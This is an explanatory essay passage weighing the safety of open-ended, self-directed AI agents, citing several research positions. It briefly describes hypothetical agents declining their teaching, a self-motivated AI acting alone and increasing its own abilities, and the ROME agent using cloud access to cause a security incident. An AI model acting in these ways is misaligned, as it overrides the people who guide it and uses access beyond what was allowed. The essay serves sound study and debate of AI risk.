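Teaching by description restricts exploration least, because it adds goals without removing any. It also makes the agent more useful, since an agent that ignored other people would be no help to them. But it offers the weakest protection, because the kitchen robot could keep breaking glasses if it is free to decline what it is taught. Teaching is therefore a good way to direct an agent towards worthwhile goals, but preventing serious harm requires a limit that the agent can't decline.

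### Should researchers build such agents at all?

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI has to be open-ended. By definition, it must do things no person can match, so it needs to form new ideas, test them and learn from the results. They doubt that a fixed dataset could teach this efficiently, because people seldom record how they made their discoveries. They also think people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI.

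This argument supports open-endedness more than it supports agents that set their own goals. One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples is AlphaGo, which kept finding new strategies for the board game Go while pursuing the fixed goal of winning. Agents that choose their own goals are only one of several routes they discuss. The argument also leaves open whether anyone should build superhuman AI. Hughes and colleagues say that a powerful open-ended system is not worth building unless people can understand and guide it, and that guiding one without losing its open-endedness is an unsolved problem.

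Opponents see the agents' independence as the danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explores what it calls "Scientist AI" as a safer path. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) contrasts AI as a tool for human goals with AI that has its own motivations. A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone uses it, whereas a self-motivated AI could act alone and might keep increasing its own abilities. But the paper also suggests that a generally intelligent system would probably not stay tied to human goals, so building only tools might not be a lasting solution.

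Sheth and colleagues take a middle position. They want safety research to come before large-scale deployment but don't call for broad restrictions on development. They consider three objections:

- Groups of agents may learn to cooperate without being constrained. They reply that cooperation in controlled tests may not last in open settings.
- Open-ended methods can expose weaknesses in other AI systems. They agree, but say that the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict.
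- Safety limits may be unenforceable, or may delay useful discoveries. They reply that studying the risks early can prevent excessive regulation later.

They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two always worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw. Its users contributed more than 5,400 add-on skills within about 60 days of launch, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. This shows that growth can outpace security, but the same happens with ordinary software, so it doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable.

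Ecoffet and colleagues argue that fixed goals may also be unsafe. A powerful agent with a slightly wrong objective might pursue it to extremes, even if it could recognise that the objective was trivial. People, by contrast, came to value art and justice although evolution selected them only for reproduction, and Ecoffet and colleagues think much of what is good in human life depends on this departure. They don't claim that machines would depart from their incentives in an equally welcome way.

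How cautious we should be depends largely on what the agent can access. Most autotelic agents move simulated blocks or play simple games, and stopping that research would prevent little direct harm. ROME did not choose its own goals, but it could run code on cloud servers, and that access was enough to cause a security incident.
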